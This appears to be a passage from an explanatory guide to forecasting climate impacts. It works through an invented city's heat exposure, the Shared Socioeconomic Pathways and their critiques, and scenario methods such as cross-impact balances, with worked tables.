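| Environmental | The world warms, and the spreading city traps more heat | Dangerous days |
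| Political | Officials change building rules and power subsidies, or let the grid decay | Share without cooling |

Ageing changes none of the three numbers, but it greatly affects how many people die, so the chosen outcome misses something important. The forecaster can forecast deaths instead, or keep the simpler measure and state that it ignores age. An item can come off the list if it would change none of the numbers and reveals no such gap.

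The rows should also be about equally detailed, just as Redelmeier and colleagues advised doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of specificity. A team of climate specialists will easily produce nine environmental rows and a single row marked "politics". Anyone who then divides importance among the rows will favour the environment before looking at any evidence.

The next step is to look back as many years as the forecast covers. A forecast made in 2026 for 2050 covers 24 years, so the comparison is with 2002. Since then the world has warmed by roughly half a degree, and its population has grown from about 6.3 billion to about 8.3 billion. Rural households in China owned about two air conditioners per hundred homes in 2002 and about ninety per hundred in 2022. Hulme looked back in this way when he compared climate with geopolitics in 2025, but he lacked a common unit. A forecaster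 who has fixed an outcome can use each driver's effect on that outcome as the unit.

Suppose that in 2002 the invented city had 1.3 million people, 85 percent of them without cooling, and 15 dangerous days a year. Its exposure was about 16.6 million person-days, and has since risen by 45 percent, to 24 million. Population growth had the largest effect. On its own, it would have multiplied exposure by 1.54, while the extra hot days would have multiplied it by 1.33 and the spread of cooling by 0.71.

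An analyst in 2002 who had foreseen the extra hot days exactly, but had assumed nothing else would change, would have forecast 22.1 million person-days, only 8 percent below the true figure. The climate-only method would have seemed to work because two large changes, population growth and the spread of cooling, nearly canceled out. The number of people without cooling rose only from 1.1 million to 1.2 million. One accurate forecast is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster identified the right causes.

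The past is a guide to how fast things can change, but not a limit. Robert Kates, who drew the impact and interaction diagrams, found in 1962 that people living on flood plains treated the worst recent flood as the worst possible one. Slovic and colleagues quote his remark that these people saw the future "as a mirror of that past". The next 24 years could bring faster warming than the last 24, or a technology with no counterpart in 2002. A driver that barely changed in the look back should stay on the list if there is a specific reason to think it could change now.

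The forecaster can then rank the drivers by how much each could change the outcome and by how uncertain that change is. The ranges below are first guesses for the city in 2050 and should be replaced when there is better evidence.

| Driver | Today | Plausible range in 2050 | Multiplies exposure by | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous days a year | 20 | 25 to 50 | 1.25 to 2.5 | 2.0 |
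| Population | 2.0 million | 1.8 to 3.5 million | 0.9 to 1.75 | 1.9 |
| Share without cooling | 60% | 15% to 70% | 0.25 to 1.17 | 4.7 |

Because the three numbers multiply, the forecaster should rank the drivers by the ratio between the high and low ends of each range, which stays the same whatever the other numbers are. By that measure cooling is by far the most uncertain driver, and population and dangerous days are about level. Ranking by subtraction gives a result that depends on the other numbers. If one driver changes at a time and the others stay at today's values, the number of dangerous days comes first, with a range from 30 million to 60 million person-days, a gap of 30 million. Cooling ranges from 6 million to 28 million, a gap of 22 million, but that gap would be 44 million if the city had 40 dangerous days a year.

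Dangerous days still deserve close attention because they increase exposure across their whole range, while cooling could increase or reduce it. More hot days are the most dependable change, so every scenario for this city should include them. The scenarios should differ most on cooling, which is the largest uncertainty and which a forecaster who considered only the climate would miss.

People who make such rankings tend to defend them. Heerma van Voss and colleagues tested 71 national risk analysts, more than half of those in one European country, and found that they often looked for evidence that would confirm a hypothesis and neglected evidence that could refute it. They did this less than master's students did, and a 40-minute training session reduced the habit in both groups. A simple precaution is to show a colleague the ranking and ask them to argue as strongly as they can that the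 lowest-ranked driver belongs at the top.

Plausible ranges also leave out rare events, which need a short list of their own. If the city's power failed for five days during a heatwave, the 800,000 people with air conditioning would lose it. That would add 4 million person-days of heat without air conditioning, a sixth of the present yearly total. It would also affect people who had never needed to learn how to get through a hot night without cooling.

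## Describing how society could change

Ranking the drivers gives a forecaster a separate range for each one, but in a real society the drivers change together. Where girls stay longer in school, births fall and incomes usually rise, and richer cities buy more cooling and can better afford to keep the power on. A forecaster therefore needs a few accounts of how society could develop that combine these changes, made as carefully as the climate projections. Researchers have already written five for the whole world, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). The forecaster still has to adapt them to one place and add what they leave out.

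### Five stories about the world

Experts wrote the SSPs as stories and added numbers afterwards. Each story covers population, schooling and health, the economy, institutions, technology and natural resources. *Post-Growth and the Lack of Diversity in the Scenario Framework* (El Skaf, 2025) describes how the writers checked each story for contradictions, in expert meetings and with a formal method called cross-impact balances. For example, a world with good schooling and high incomes should not also have high birth rates.

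| Pathway | The story in brief | Schooling | Migration | World population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, Sustainability | Countries cooperate, inequality shrinks, people use fewer resources | Expands fast | Medium | 7.4 billion |
| SSP2, Middle of the Road | Past trends roughly continue | Follows the average historical path | Medium | 9.9 billion |
| SSP3, Regional Rivalry | Nationalism grows and countries put their own security first | Stalls | Half the medium | 14.5 billion |
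| SSP4, Inequality | An educated elite pulls away from everyone else | Very unequal | Medium | 13.3 billion |
| SSP5, Fossil-fuelled Development | Economies grow fast on coal, oil and gas | Expands fast | Twice the medium | About 7.4 billion |

The five pathways differ by design in how hard it would be to cut emissions and to adapt to warming. Both are easy in SSP1 and hard in SSP3. Adapting is the harder task in SSP4 and cutting emissions is the harder one in SSP5, while SSP2 lies in between. Climate has therefore shaped even the social half of climate scenarios. The five may leave out the futures that matter most to a forecaster asking about pensions, or about heat in one city.

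### Turning the stories into figures

Demographers make their projections first, because economists need the results. *Updating the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) Global Population and Human Capital Projections* (KC, Dhakad and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure used at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna. The demographers divide the people of 200 countries by age, sex and six levels of schooling, then project the population five years at a time, using separate rates of birth, death and migration for each group. Once a country's fertility has fallen to 1.8 children per woman, they assume that women with at most primary schooling will come to have about 1.4 times as many children as women who studied beyond secondary school.

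The demographers then turn each story into rates of birth, death and school progression. For SSP3, they set birth rates 20 percent above the medium assumption until 2040 and 25 percent above it from 2060. They assume that death rates fall slowly and that children progress through school at 2020 rates. By 2100, SSP3 has almost twice as many people as SSP1. In SSP2, the share of adults over 25 who have studied beyond secondary school rises from 18 percent in 2020 to 29 percent in 2050, and the share of African adults with no schooling falls from 34 to 16 percent.

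Leiwen Jiang and Brian O'Neill projected in 2017 that the share of people living in urban areas would reach 60 percent by 2100 in SSP3, 79 percent in SSP2, and 92 percent in SSP1, SSP4 and SSP5.

Economists turn population and schooling into income. Crespo Cuaresma and Zellmann (2024), in *GDP Projections under the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, use a production function:

Y = A × K^α × ∏ L_jk^β_jk.

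Y is a country's output, K its capital and A its productivity. L_jk is the number of workers in age group j with schooling level k, and the exponents measure how much each input adds to output. The economists estimated the exponents from data on 171 countries between 1970 and 2019. Better schooling raises output in two ways. It changes the mix of workers, and it raises A because educated people invent more and copy others' inventions faster.

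Dellink, Chateau and colleagues (2024), in *Updating the economic projections of the SSPs*, make the copying explicit. Every country has a long-run productivity frontier F, which depends partly on how it regulates its markets, and closes part of the gap each year:

A(t) = A(t−1) × [F(t−1) / A(t−1)]^ρ.

Countries with a larger ρ catch up faster, and more open economies have a larger ρ. If ρ is 0.02 and the frontier stands still, a country at 20 percent of its frontier would reach 38 percent after 25 years and 70 percent after 75. Poor countries in such a model catch up unless something outside the equation stops them.

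A third team, at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has made its own income projections. IIASA recommends running an analysis with all three sets. It labels one set "illustrative" but warns users not to treat it as the central case.

### What the newest release changed

Riahi and van Vuuren announced the first full update of the SSP projections in 2024, in *New release of the socioeconomic projections of the SSPs (version 3.0)*. IIASA's *Basic Drivers* (2025) describes the current release, from May 2025. The five stories are the same, but the projections now start from 2020 instead of 2010, account for the pandemic and handle migration better. The changes to SSP2 are small globally but very large for some countries.

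| Population in 2050, SSP2 | 2013 version | Updated version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 9.17 billion | 9.59 billion | +5% |
| Africa | 2.02 billion | 2.43 billion | +20% |
| Ethiopia | 159 million | 209 million | +31% |
| Pakistan | 286 million | 370 million | +29% |
| Egypt | 126 million | 163 million | +29% |
| India | 1,715 million | 1,620 million | −6% |
| United States | 400 million | 377 million | −6% |

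KC and colleagues explain that fewer children are dying than they had expected and birth rates in many African countries are falling more slowly than they had projected. By 2020, ten years into the old projection, Egypt and Ethiopia already had 12 percent more people than expected. A forecaster who used the old SSP2 figure for Ethiopia would have planned for 50 million too few people in 2050, and no climate model could have revealed the mistake. More revisions are likely, because demographers in a 2023 survey expected births in high-fertility countries to fall more slowly than even the new projections assume, and births in low-fertility countries to stay very low instead of recovering.

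By contrast, Crespo Cuaresma and Zellmann project lower average income per person in all five pathways than they did before. They now expect less schooling, smaller productivity gains and slower catch-up by poor countries. A larger population with lower incomes will usually be harder to protect from heat, floods or hunger.

Many studies still use the old numbers. PNNL's *Core Model Proposal #399* (2025) shows that GCAM, a widely used American model of energy, land and emissions, was still using the 2013 figures in October of that year. The urban projections are old too, since IIASA said in May 2025 that researchers were still working on new ones. Readers comparing two studies should check which release each one uses, because a difference between the results may have nothing to do with warming.

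### Pairing a society with a climate

Climate researchers arrange their scenarios in a grid. The columns are the five SSPs, and the rows are levels of radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, measured in watts per square metre. A level of 1.9 corresponds to about 1.5°C of warming by 2100, and 8.5 to about 4.3°C. In a label such as SSP5–8.5, the 5 identifies the society and the 8.5 is the forcing level.

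To fill the grid, modellers first estimate each society's emissions without new climate policies. SSP1 ends at about 5 watts and SSP5 at about 8.5. They then add policies, such as a carbon price, until the society reaches a lower row. Some cells stay empty. El Skaf notes that the models could not limit warming to 1.5°C under SSP3 and barely did so under SSP4.

Someone studying emissions policy reads down a column, where society stays the same and the warming changes. A forecaster of impacts should also compare the different societies along a row. In the 2°C row, for example, the same warming affects populations that differ greatly in size, income and schooling.

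The modellers leave climate damage out of the SSPs' income projections, so the projections can serve as a baseline in which society changes and the climate does no further harm. But anyone who quotes them as a forecast of actual incomes is assuming that warming won't reduce incomes.

### From the world to one city

An SSP describes the world and its countries, so a forecaster working on a city or an industry has to extend it. *Emerging regional perspectives of global climate change scenarios* (Pedde, Kok and colleagues, 2025) reviews 155 studies from 2014 to 2021 that extended SSPs to particular regions. About two-thirds of them started from the global figures, scaled them down and calculated impacts such as crop losses. Only sixteen started from the place, usually with the help of local people. About a third of the studies covered Europe, and none had a lead author based at an African institution.

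Starting from local views can change the scenarios a good deal. In Hungary, participants doubted that their country would follow the fast, fossil-fuelled growth of SSP5. In Flensburg, a German port, participants wanted as little change as possible, and the researchers dropped SSP4 and used a scenario like SSP2, the middle pathway. Unlike the Hungarian objection, which is evidence about how the country works, the Flensburg choice is a preference. A forecaster who lets people remove the futures they dislike will end up with too narrow a set. Some European teams instead left out SSP2 to make their set more varied.

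Researchers who scale down the global figures often apply one national growth rate everywhere. *Projecting Drivers of Human Vulnerability under the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Rohat, 2018) describes a study that used the US growth rate for Houston. Another study undercounted the people exposed to floods because it applied national rates to flood-prone areas, although the researchers knew that such areas usually grow faster.

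The invented city shows how large the error can be. Suppose its country has 40 million people, 40 percent of them in towns and cities. The city's 2.0 million people are then one-eighth of the 16 million urban residents. Suppose also that by 2050 the country grows by 40 percent, to 56 million, and half its people live in urban areas. If the city keeps its one-eighth share, it will have 3.5 million people. Applying the national growth rate to the city would give 2.8 million, which leaves out 700,000 people, most of them people who moved from villages, or their children.

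To project a city's population, a forecaster needs the national population, the urban share and the city's share of urban residents. WorldPop, a research group that maps population, offers a quicker option: projections for every square kilometre of the world in each SSP. These match the national totals but may put people in the wrong places, so the forecaster should compare them with the city's own records and housing plans.

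Vulnerability is harder to project than population. Rohat found that most health studies using the SSPs changed only the number of people exposed, usually because nobody had projected anything else at the right scale. He suggests borrowing from existing scenarios. Europe already had separate sets of scenarios for demography, land use and the environment, each with detailed figures. Researchers matched the scenarios whose stories were closest to SSP1, SSP3 and so on, then used their figures to fill in details such as living arrangements and life expectancy. This method takes little effort, but it carries over any mistakes in the older work.

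### Wars, breaks and countries that stay poor

The economist Richard Tol complains in *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) that in the SSPs populations grow whatever the economy does, incomes converge and "world peace breaks out".

He is right about the figures, but less so about the stories, since regional conflicts are part of SSP3's story. The figures also reflect wars that have already begun, through their starting data. For example, KC and colleagues moved nine million Ukrainian refugees abroad in their projections and assumed that most would eventually return. But in the figures, no new war interrupts any country's growth between now and 2100. The figures are weakest where conflict and collapse have done the most damage. IIASA keeps its income projections for Afghanistan, Palestine, Syria and Venezuela on a separate sheet and warns against using them for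 single countries. Those projections assume no further shocks to the four economies after 2020.

Tol's point about population needs more care, because demographers match births to each story. SSP3 and SSP4, which have the most people, also have the slowest economic growth, and none of the rich worlds in the SSPs has 12 or 13 billion people. That partly answers Breakthrough Journal's *Rich World, Poor World*, which objects that a rich world is very unlikely to have a population that large. But the match is fixed in advance, so if a forecaster halves a country's income in SSP2 to represent a war, its birth rate doesn't change.

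In 2019, Halvard Buhaug, who had disputed the 2009 forecast of African civil wars, and Jonas Vestby made the most useful criticism of the SSPs' income projections. They argued that the history of the developing world does not support the assumption that poor countries will catch up with rich ones without major interruptions, and that even the most pessimistic SSP is therefore too optimistic about the poorest countries. The Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, has a lower income per person today than at independence in 1960. If they are right, studies that use the SSPs will understate the harm from climate change, because they assume people will have money for protection that they may never get.

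IIASA, one of the SSPs' developers, concedes part of this, saying that the five pathways may not cover a wide enough range for every factor and giving income convergence as its example. The newest projections partly fix this with slower convergence, which lowers the income path but keeps it smooth.

Paul Raskin and Rob Swart named the preference for smooth paths "continuity bias" in 2020. *Global Discontinuity* (2023) develops the idea and gives reasons for the bias: scientists are wary of speculation, governments have to agree on the scenarios they sponsor, and modellers fit their equations to the past. The IPCC explicitly left surprises and disasters out of its 2000 emissions scenarios.

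Many analysts argue that shocks average out over a century, and they took this view of the 2008 recession. That may be roughly true for the world's total emissions in 2100. The argument is weak for a forecast about one country in 2050, because that country could spend a third of the intervening years at war or recovering from it.

### Growth, power and fast technical change

In all five SSPs, the world economy grows throughout the century. El Skaf thinks this narrows the choices that politicians see. If the economy must keep growing, a scenario can meet the Paris temperature targets only by removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air or by cutting emissions very fast while output rises. Some researchers want to study a third option, in which rich countries stop growing their economies and share more. This is hard to do with the SSPs, which include slow growth only alongside rivalry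 or deep inequality. In 2020, Iago Otero and colleagues proposed an "SSP0" in which society looks beyond economic growth. The SSPs' makers replied that year that the five pathways do leave out futures with little or no growth in rich countries, and that a review might be needed.

El Skaf's argument is about what scientists should offer politicians. Forecasters have a different reason to care, because growth could also stop without anyone wanting it to, through ageing, debt or war. A rich country that planned for stable output would treat its poor very differently from one that reached it unintentionally, so one "no growth" scenario cannot represent both.

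Pereira, Gibson and colleagues say in *Solving science conundrums in the climate-nature-equity polycrisis with integrated transformative scenarios* (May 2026) that the models represent gender, inequality, the quality of government, conflict and cultural values poorly. They want scenarios in which people change who holds power and who pays. Riahi and van Vuuren, who lead the SSP work, are co-authors, so the paper is partly self-criticism. It lists repairs that modellers have begun, such as adding trade and geopolitics, limits on what institutions can carry out, and payments from rich to poor countries. Its main aim is to describe better futures and how to reach them, but forecasters need the missing social detail just as much to describe bad futures.

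Nikas, Sampedro and colleagues, in *The challenge with climate-energy-economy models in constructing fair and equitable climate futures*, add that modellers often group very different poor countries into one region. The SSPs have population and income figures for individual countries, but that detail is lost when modellers feed the figures into coarser models of energy and land. Forecasters should therefore use the national figures.

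Fast technical change is missing for the same reason as war. Economists estimated the catching-up equations from the past half-century, so the equations would not include a technology that raised growth well above the rates of that period. *Global Discontinuity* names AI as a possible cause of a break, mainly because false information could feed unrest. Shell's planners have built a scenario around growth led by AI. AI could feed unrest and raise growth at the same time.

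Forecasters can easily include income growth in a scenario. One extra percentage point of growth a year from 2026 would make incomes 27 percent higher by 2050 than they would otherwise be. Planners can test whether a plan would still work at that income level without believing that incomes will rise that much.

### Adding war and government

Researchers have filled two of these gaps with figures. In 2016, Håvard Hegre and colleagues forecast civil conflict under each SSP. They used data from 1960 to 2013 to estimate how a country's population, schooling and income relate to its chance of being in conflict. They then applied the SSPs' figures for each country and simulated conflict year by year to 2100, because a war this year makes a war next year more likely. Simulated conflict fell most in the pathways with heavy investment in schooling and poverty reduction. SSP1 was about as peaceful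 as SSP5, and the gains were largest in the poorest countries.

These results are probably too hopeful, because Hegre and colleagues used income projections that assume no wars. War makes countries poorer, which makes further war more likely. The economist Paul Collier estimated in 1999 that a civil war costs a country about 2.2 percent of its income per person for each year it lasts. At that rate, a seven-year war leaves a country 14 percent poorer than it would have been. If its income would otherwise have doubled by 2050, it reaches only about 1.7 times its starting level. Some countries lose much more, such as Syria, whose output fell by more than half in the decade after 2010.

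In 2023, Kristina Petrova, Hegre and colleagues added the effects of conflict and economic growth on each other to the SSPs, which lowered projected growth. A forecaster can make a rough version of this adjustment by hand, by taking the SSP income projection for a country at risk of war and subtracting the estimated loss from a war of a stated length.

Pedde and colleagues report a related finding for sub-Saharan Africa. Witmer and colleagues (2017) projected violence under different climates and societies, and found that the risk followed changes in political rights and inclusive government more closely than it followed unusual temperatures.

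Marina Andrijevic and colleagues projected the quality of government in 2020. They estimated how an index of it, built from World Bank indicators, relates to countries' income and schooling, and used that relationship to project the index under each SSP. In SSP3, 30 percent of the world's people would still live under weak government in 2050, compared with almost nobody in SSP1. This matters because, at any level of warming, a weak government struggles to maintain a power grid, enforce a building code or warn people about a heatwave.

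Hegre's and Andrijevic's teams based their projections on the SSPs' income and schooling figures, so the projections mostly reflect differences already in those figures. Venezuela was one of the richest countries in Latin America in 1980, and a projection of this kind would have shown its public services continuing to improve. Forecasters should use such figures for the usual case, and write the collapse of a seemingly safe state such as Venezuela into a scenario by hand.

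An online hub now collects more than 15 such additions to the SSPs, according to IAMC (2024), the consortium of modelling teams. The hub's regional averages still use the 2013 population and income figures, so national values are safer to use.

### Three societies for the city in 2050

The city's forecaster can now replace separate guesses about population and cooling with three accounts of the country around it.

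In the open society, which is close to SSP1, trade and borders stay fairly open and girls stay in school. Families have fewer children, other towns grow and take some of the newcomers, and cheap imported air conditioners sell widely.

In the rival but capable society, the world splits into blocs and imported equipment costs more, but the government and the power grid still work. None of the SSPs describes such a country, because SSP3 combines rivalry with slow growth and poor schooling. But South Korea and Taiwan grew rich while facing hostile neighbours, so the combination is worth including.

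In the society marked by rivalry and poverty, schooling stalls and a war breaks out across the border. Refugees and villagers crowd into the city, as they did for decades in Khartoum. Incomes barely grow and nobody repairs the power grid.

| | Today | Open | Rival but capable | Rival and poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National population | 40 million | 48 million | 56 million | 64 million |
| Share in towns and cities | 40% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
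| City's share of urban residents | 12.5% | 11.4% | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| City population | 2.0 million | 3.0 million | 3.5 million | 4.0 million |
| Residents who can afford cooling | 50% | 89% | 65% | 50% |
| Of those, share with steady power | 80% | 90% | 85% | 60% |
| Share without cooling | 60% | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| People without cooling | 1.2 million | 0.6 million | 1.6 million | 2.8 million |

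The figures are invented, but each has a reason that somebody can dispute. A forecaster would use a projection of government, for instance, to estimate the share of residents with steady power. In the poor society, the same share of residents can afford cooling as today, but the share without cooling rises from 60 to 70 percent because the power fails more often. A forecaster who projected cooling from income alone would have missed this increase.

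The poor society has 4.0 million people, more than the first ranking's maximum of 3.5 million, which did not allow for a large influx of refugees. This widens the population range to 1.8 to 4.0 million. The highest value is now 2.2 times the lowest, so population ranks slightly above dangerous days, which has a ratio of 2.0. Cooling still ranks far above both.

With today's 20 dangerous days a year, the open society would have 12 million person-days of exposure, the capable one 31.5 million and the poor one 56 million, compared with 24 million now. Even without any warming, the poor society's exposure would be almost five times the open one's. Quoting these totals as a forecast would repeat the climate-only mistake in reverse, because they account for changes in society but not in the climate.

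## Combining the causes into scenarios that hold together

The city's forecaster wrote the three societies by intuition and left out the climate. Before adding heat, the forecaster needs to check that the parts of each society can exist together and that no equally sensible combination is missing. Planners mostly use one of three methods for this, which differ in how many drivers they can handle and how easily one driver can crowd out the rest.

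### Two drivers, four stories

Teams usually start with the two-by-two matrix. They pick the two drivers they consider most important and uncertain, give each two contrasting states, and cross them to get four corners. They then write a story for each corner. Global Business Network, a consultancy co-founded by former Shell planner Peter Schwartz, spread the method in the 1990s. The method remains popular because a team can finish in a day or two and everyone can remember four stories.

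*Exploring "big picture" scenarios for resilience in social–ecological systems* (Lazurko, Schweizer and Armitage, 2023) describes scenario stories as working out what follows when two drivers interact. Every other driver can therefore appear only as a consequence of those two. Climate is often one of them. In the scenarios of the NGFS, a group of central banks, both concern climate, since one is the damage from warming and the other is the disruption from climate policy.

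Suppose the city's team crosses heat (30 or 40 dangerous days a year) with world politics (open or rival). The rival half of the matrix has to cover both the capable society, where 1.6 million people lack cooling, and the poor one, where 2.8 million do. A writer who wants four distinct stories will be tempted to put the capable society in the milder corner and the poor one in the hotter corner. Readers will then see 1.2 million more people without cooling in the hotter world, with heat as the only difference the diagram shows between those corners. The team will have unintentionally reduced the future to climate.

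Choosing the axes by rank doesn't solve this. Cooling and population ranked as the most uncertain drivers for the city, but a matrix built on those two leaves out heat.

### Listing every combination

The Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis in the 1940s, partly to search for new kinds of jet engine. To use it, a forecaster lists the drivers, gives each a few possible states and writes out every combination. The forecaster then checks whether each pair of states could exist together, and strikes out every combination that contains an impossible pair.

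In the city example, three social drivers have two states each. World politics is open or rival, cheap cooling spreads fast or slowly, and the city government is strong or weak. That makes eight combinations, or 16 with two levels of heat. The forecaster might strike out fast cooling with weak government, because few families buy an air conditioner when the power keeps failing. Slow cooling with strong government might go too, because a well-run city with steady power would not stay without cooling for 24 years. Four societies remain, three of which the forecaster had already written. The fourth, a badly run city with little cooling in an open, trading world, would not have come from any corner of the matrix.

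The method can handle many drivers because the forecaster judges them in pairs, and a computer can then remove every scenario that contains an impossible pair. But the forecaster can only mark a pair as possible or impossible. Rivalry between blocs, for example, makes imported air conditioners more expensive but not impossible to buy. If the forecaster strikes out the pair of rivalry and cooling, the scenarios with a capable city in a world of rival blocs are lost, and if the pair stays, the scenarios don't show that rivalry makes cooling harder. A list of impossible pairs also can't record whether good government leads to cooling or cooling leads to good government.

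### Scoring the influences

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, at the University of Stuttgart, published the method of cross-impact balances in 2006. The forecaster scores how strongly each state of one driver pushes towards or away from each state of another, from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour). Each score reflects whether the first state, with nothing else known about the future, would make the second more or less likely, and whether the effect would be slight, moderate or strong. By convention, a state's scores across the alternatives of another driver add up to zero, because a push towards one alternative is a push away from the others.

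These are the scores for the city. Each row shows what one state does to the states in the columns.

| | Fast cooling | Slow cooling | Strong government | Weak government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open politics | +3 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Rival politics | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Fast cooling | | | +2 | −2 |
| Slow cooling | | | −2 | +2 |
| Strong government | +2 | −2 | | |
| Weak government | −2 | +2 | | |

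Each score needs a reason that someone can dispute. Open trade brings in cheap air conditioners, which is a strong effect. Rivalry raises prices, but local factories offset some of the effect, so the score is only −1. Households with cooling work better in the heat, pay their power bills and complain when the grid fails, all of which helps the city govern well. A strong government keeps the power on, which makes an air conditioner worth buying. Nothing in one city affects world politics, so that driver has no column.

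The forecaster then takes one combination at a time and adds up the support for each state:

support for state s of driver j = sum of the scores that the chosen states of all the other drivers give to s.

A scenario holds together if, for each driver, the chosen state has at least as much support as every alternative. The states of world politics always tie at zero, so only cooling and government can fail this test.

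One scenario combines rival politics, fast cooling and strong government. Fast cooling gets −1 from rivalry and +2 from strong government, for a total of +1, while slow cooling totals −1. Strong government gets −1 from rivalry and +2 from fast cooling, also for a total of +1, while weak government totals −1. Both chosen states score higher than their alternatives, so the scenario holds together. The table gives the results for all eight scenarios. When each driver has two states, the alternative always has the opposite score, so a negative score for a chosen state means the scenario fails.

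| World politics | Cooling | Government | Support for chosen cooling | Support for chosen government | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Fast | Strong | +5 | +3 | Yes |
| Open | Fast | Weak | +1 | −3 | No |
| Open | Slow | Strong | −5 | −1 | No |
| Open | Slow | Weak | −1 | +1 | No |
| Rival | Fast | Strong | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Rival | Fast | Weak | −3 | −1 | No |
| Rival | Slow | Strong | −1 | −3 | No |
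| Rival | Slow | Weak | +3 | +3 | Yes |

Three combinations hold together: the open society, the rival but capable society, and the rival and poor society. The states are coarse, so "fast" covers both the open city, where 89 percent of residents can afford cooling, and the capable one, where 65 percent can.

The badly run city in an open world survived the morphological analysis but fails here by one point, because cheap imports (+3) outweigh the effect of bad government (−2). If the forecaster had judged the effect of open trade to be moderate (+2), the scores for cooling would tie and the city would have four societies. The forecaster should therefore either justify the +3 or write the fourth story.

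World politics affects the city government more than its direct scores in the table suggest. Those scores are only +1 and −1, but open politics also speeds up cooling, which adds another +2 to strong government. In *Beyond Consistent Scenarios*, Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld (2026) warn that the raw scores mislead people about which drivers matter most, because the scores record only direct links. The paper provides a way to add up the indirect ones.

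### Heat as a fourth driver

Heat now goes into the table like the other causes. Forty dangerously hot days a year gives strong government a score of −1, because power failures and full hospitals use up money and attention. Thirty days gives it 0. Nothing in the table affects heat. A rival world might well burn more coal, but differences in emissions take decades to change temperatures much.

Six of the 16 combinations hold together, one for each of the three societies at each level of heat. More heat affects the societies differently. At 40 days, strong government in the open city still has a support of +2, and weak government in the poor city becomes more firmly established. In the rival but capable city, the support for strong government falls from +1 to 0, which ties it with weak government. If the government did weaken, cooling would slow down, with −1 from rivalry and −2 from weak government,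 and the city would become the poor society and stay that way.

In this table, 40 days of heat doesn't produce a distinct society, but it leaves one of the three close to collapse. A forecaster who put heat on an axis of a matrix would have had to choose between a city that copes and a city that fails. Heat probably also makes people buy more air conditioners, but adding a score of +1 for fast cooling to reflect this leaves the same six scenarios.

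A single driver can still dominate the scenarios if its scores are large enough. If 40 days is scored −3 instead of −1, the rival but capable city disappears from the hotter world, and strong government in the open city only ties. A team of climate specialists might give that −3 in good faith, so it helps to have someone else score the heat row, answering the same question about heat as about trade or government.

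### Testing scenarios that researchers had already used

Two decades of climate research drew on the scenarios in the IPCC's 2000 emissions report. Its four main storylines combined a focus on either the economy or the environment with a world that either grows together or stays regional, and the report presented them as equally sound. *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (Schweizer and Kriegler, 2012) applied the same test, cross-impact balances, and found that the four varied widely in consistency. It also found that futures with very carbon-intensive development were underrepresented.

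Vanessa Schweizer had reached similar results in her doctoral thesis, which she summarises in the *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*. Some storylines described self-reinforcing trends, and others described worlds in transition. Highly carbon-intensive futures, possibly with higher emissions than any in the IPCC's report, were perfectly consistent and stayed highly robust when she altered the judgements. The scenarios with the lowest emissions became much more consistent when she gave global environmental policy more influence. Kemp-Benedict (2012), in *Telling better stories*, concluded that the method should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios.

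Schweizer noted in the fellowship report that emissions had recently been tracking the highest rates the IPCC considered, which seemed to confirm her result. Since about 2010, however, emissions have grown much more slowly, and researchers on both sides of the *Climate Endgame* exchange now regard the highest pathways as unlikely. The coal-heavy worlds may still have been consistent, because consistency means that the parts of a future support one another, and this can be true of several futures when only one happens. Song, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency of Energy Transition*, recommend the method as a filter before modelling, and point out that a consistent scenario may be unlikely.

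Schweizer and Brian O'Neill applied the method to the SSPs while researchers were still designing them. In 2011 they asked 74 experts which social factors would make it hard to cut emissions or to adapt. Of the 25 who answered in time, 84 percent chose income per person, the most common answer, followed by extreme poverty and population. Schweizer and O'Neill settled on 13 factors with three trends each, which makes 1,594,323 combinations. They collected 1,404 scores from 19 experts, who each scored only the factors in their own field.

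They kept the 1,000 most consistent combinations and sorted them by how hard it would be to cut emissions and to adapt. All five types of SSP appeared, but unevenly. In 850 of the combinations, the two tasks were easy, middling or hard together, as in SSP1, SSP2 and SSP3. The other 150 were split between the two mixed types, in which one task is hard and the other easy. For both of their expert panels, weak government distinguished the worlds where adapting was hard from those where it was easy. In their sketch, the fifth type was a world of continuing trends and little innovation, quite unlike the fast-growing SSP5 that researchers eventually adopted.

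A forecaster should not read 850 out of 1,000 as a probability, because the count depends on how Schweizer and O'Neill drew the boundaries and weighted the factors. The finding about government is more useful, since anyone building scenarios from model output alone would have missed it.

### Shocks within a scenario

A scenario that holds together may still be easy to disrupt. Suppose a banking crisis in the rival but capable city lowers support for strong government by two points for several years. At 30 dangerous days, that support falls from +1 to −1, so the government weakens and cooling slows. When the crisis ends, rivalry contributes −1 to that support and slow cooling −2, so the city doesn't recover by itself.

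| At 30 dangerous days | Support for strong government | Effect of a two-point crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Open | +3 | Falls to +1, so the government stays strong |
| Rival but capable | +1 | Falls to −1, so the city becomes the poor society |
| Rival and poor | −3 | Falls to −5, so the government stays weak |

A push of more than one point ruins the capable city, and only a push of more than three points would rescue the poor one. With 40 dangerous days, any push ruins the capable city. Heat therefore matters here more because it reduces the size of crisis the city can survive than because it causes the crisis.

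In *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (April 2026), Andrew Ross, an energy researcher at Forschungszentrum Jülich in Germany, studied shocks like these on a larger scale. He modelled 15 factors in Germany's energy transition, each with three possible states, in five-year steps from 2025 to 2050. He simulated four kinds of pathway, with 500 runs of each. The first kind had a single large disturbance in 2030. The second compared three worlds, each with its own table of scores. In the third kind, the scores were uncertain and became more so in later periods. The fourth had only random disturbances.

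Ross argues that the single band around a central line, which most planners would use to show all of this, hides why outcomes differ. A planner needs to know whether a bad result came from a shock, a different world or doubt about how the factors interact. Germany ended with high emissions in 14 of the 500 runs with uncertain scores (2.8 percent), and in none or almost none of the others. A forecaster who trusted the central scores would hardly have seen that outcome.

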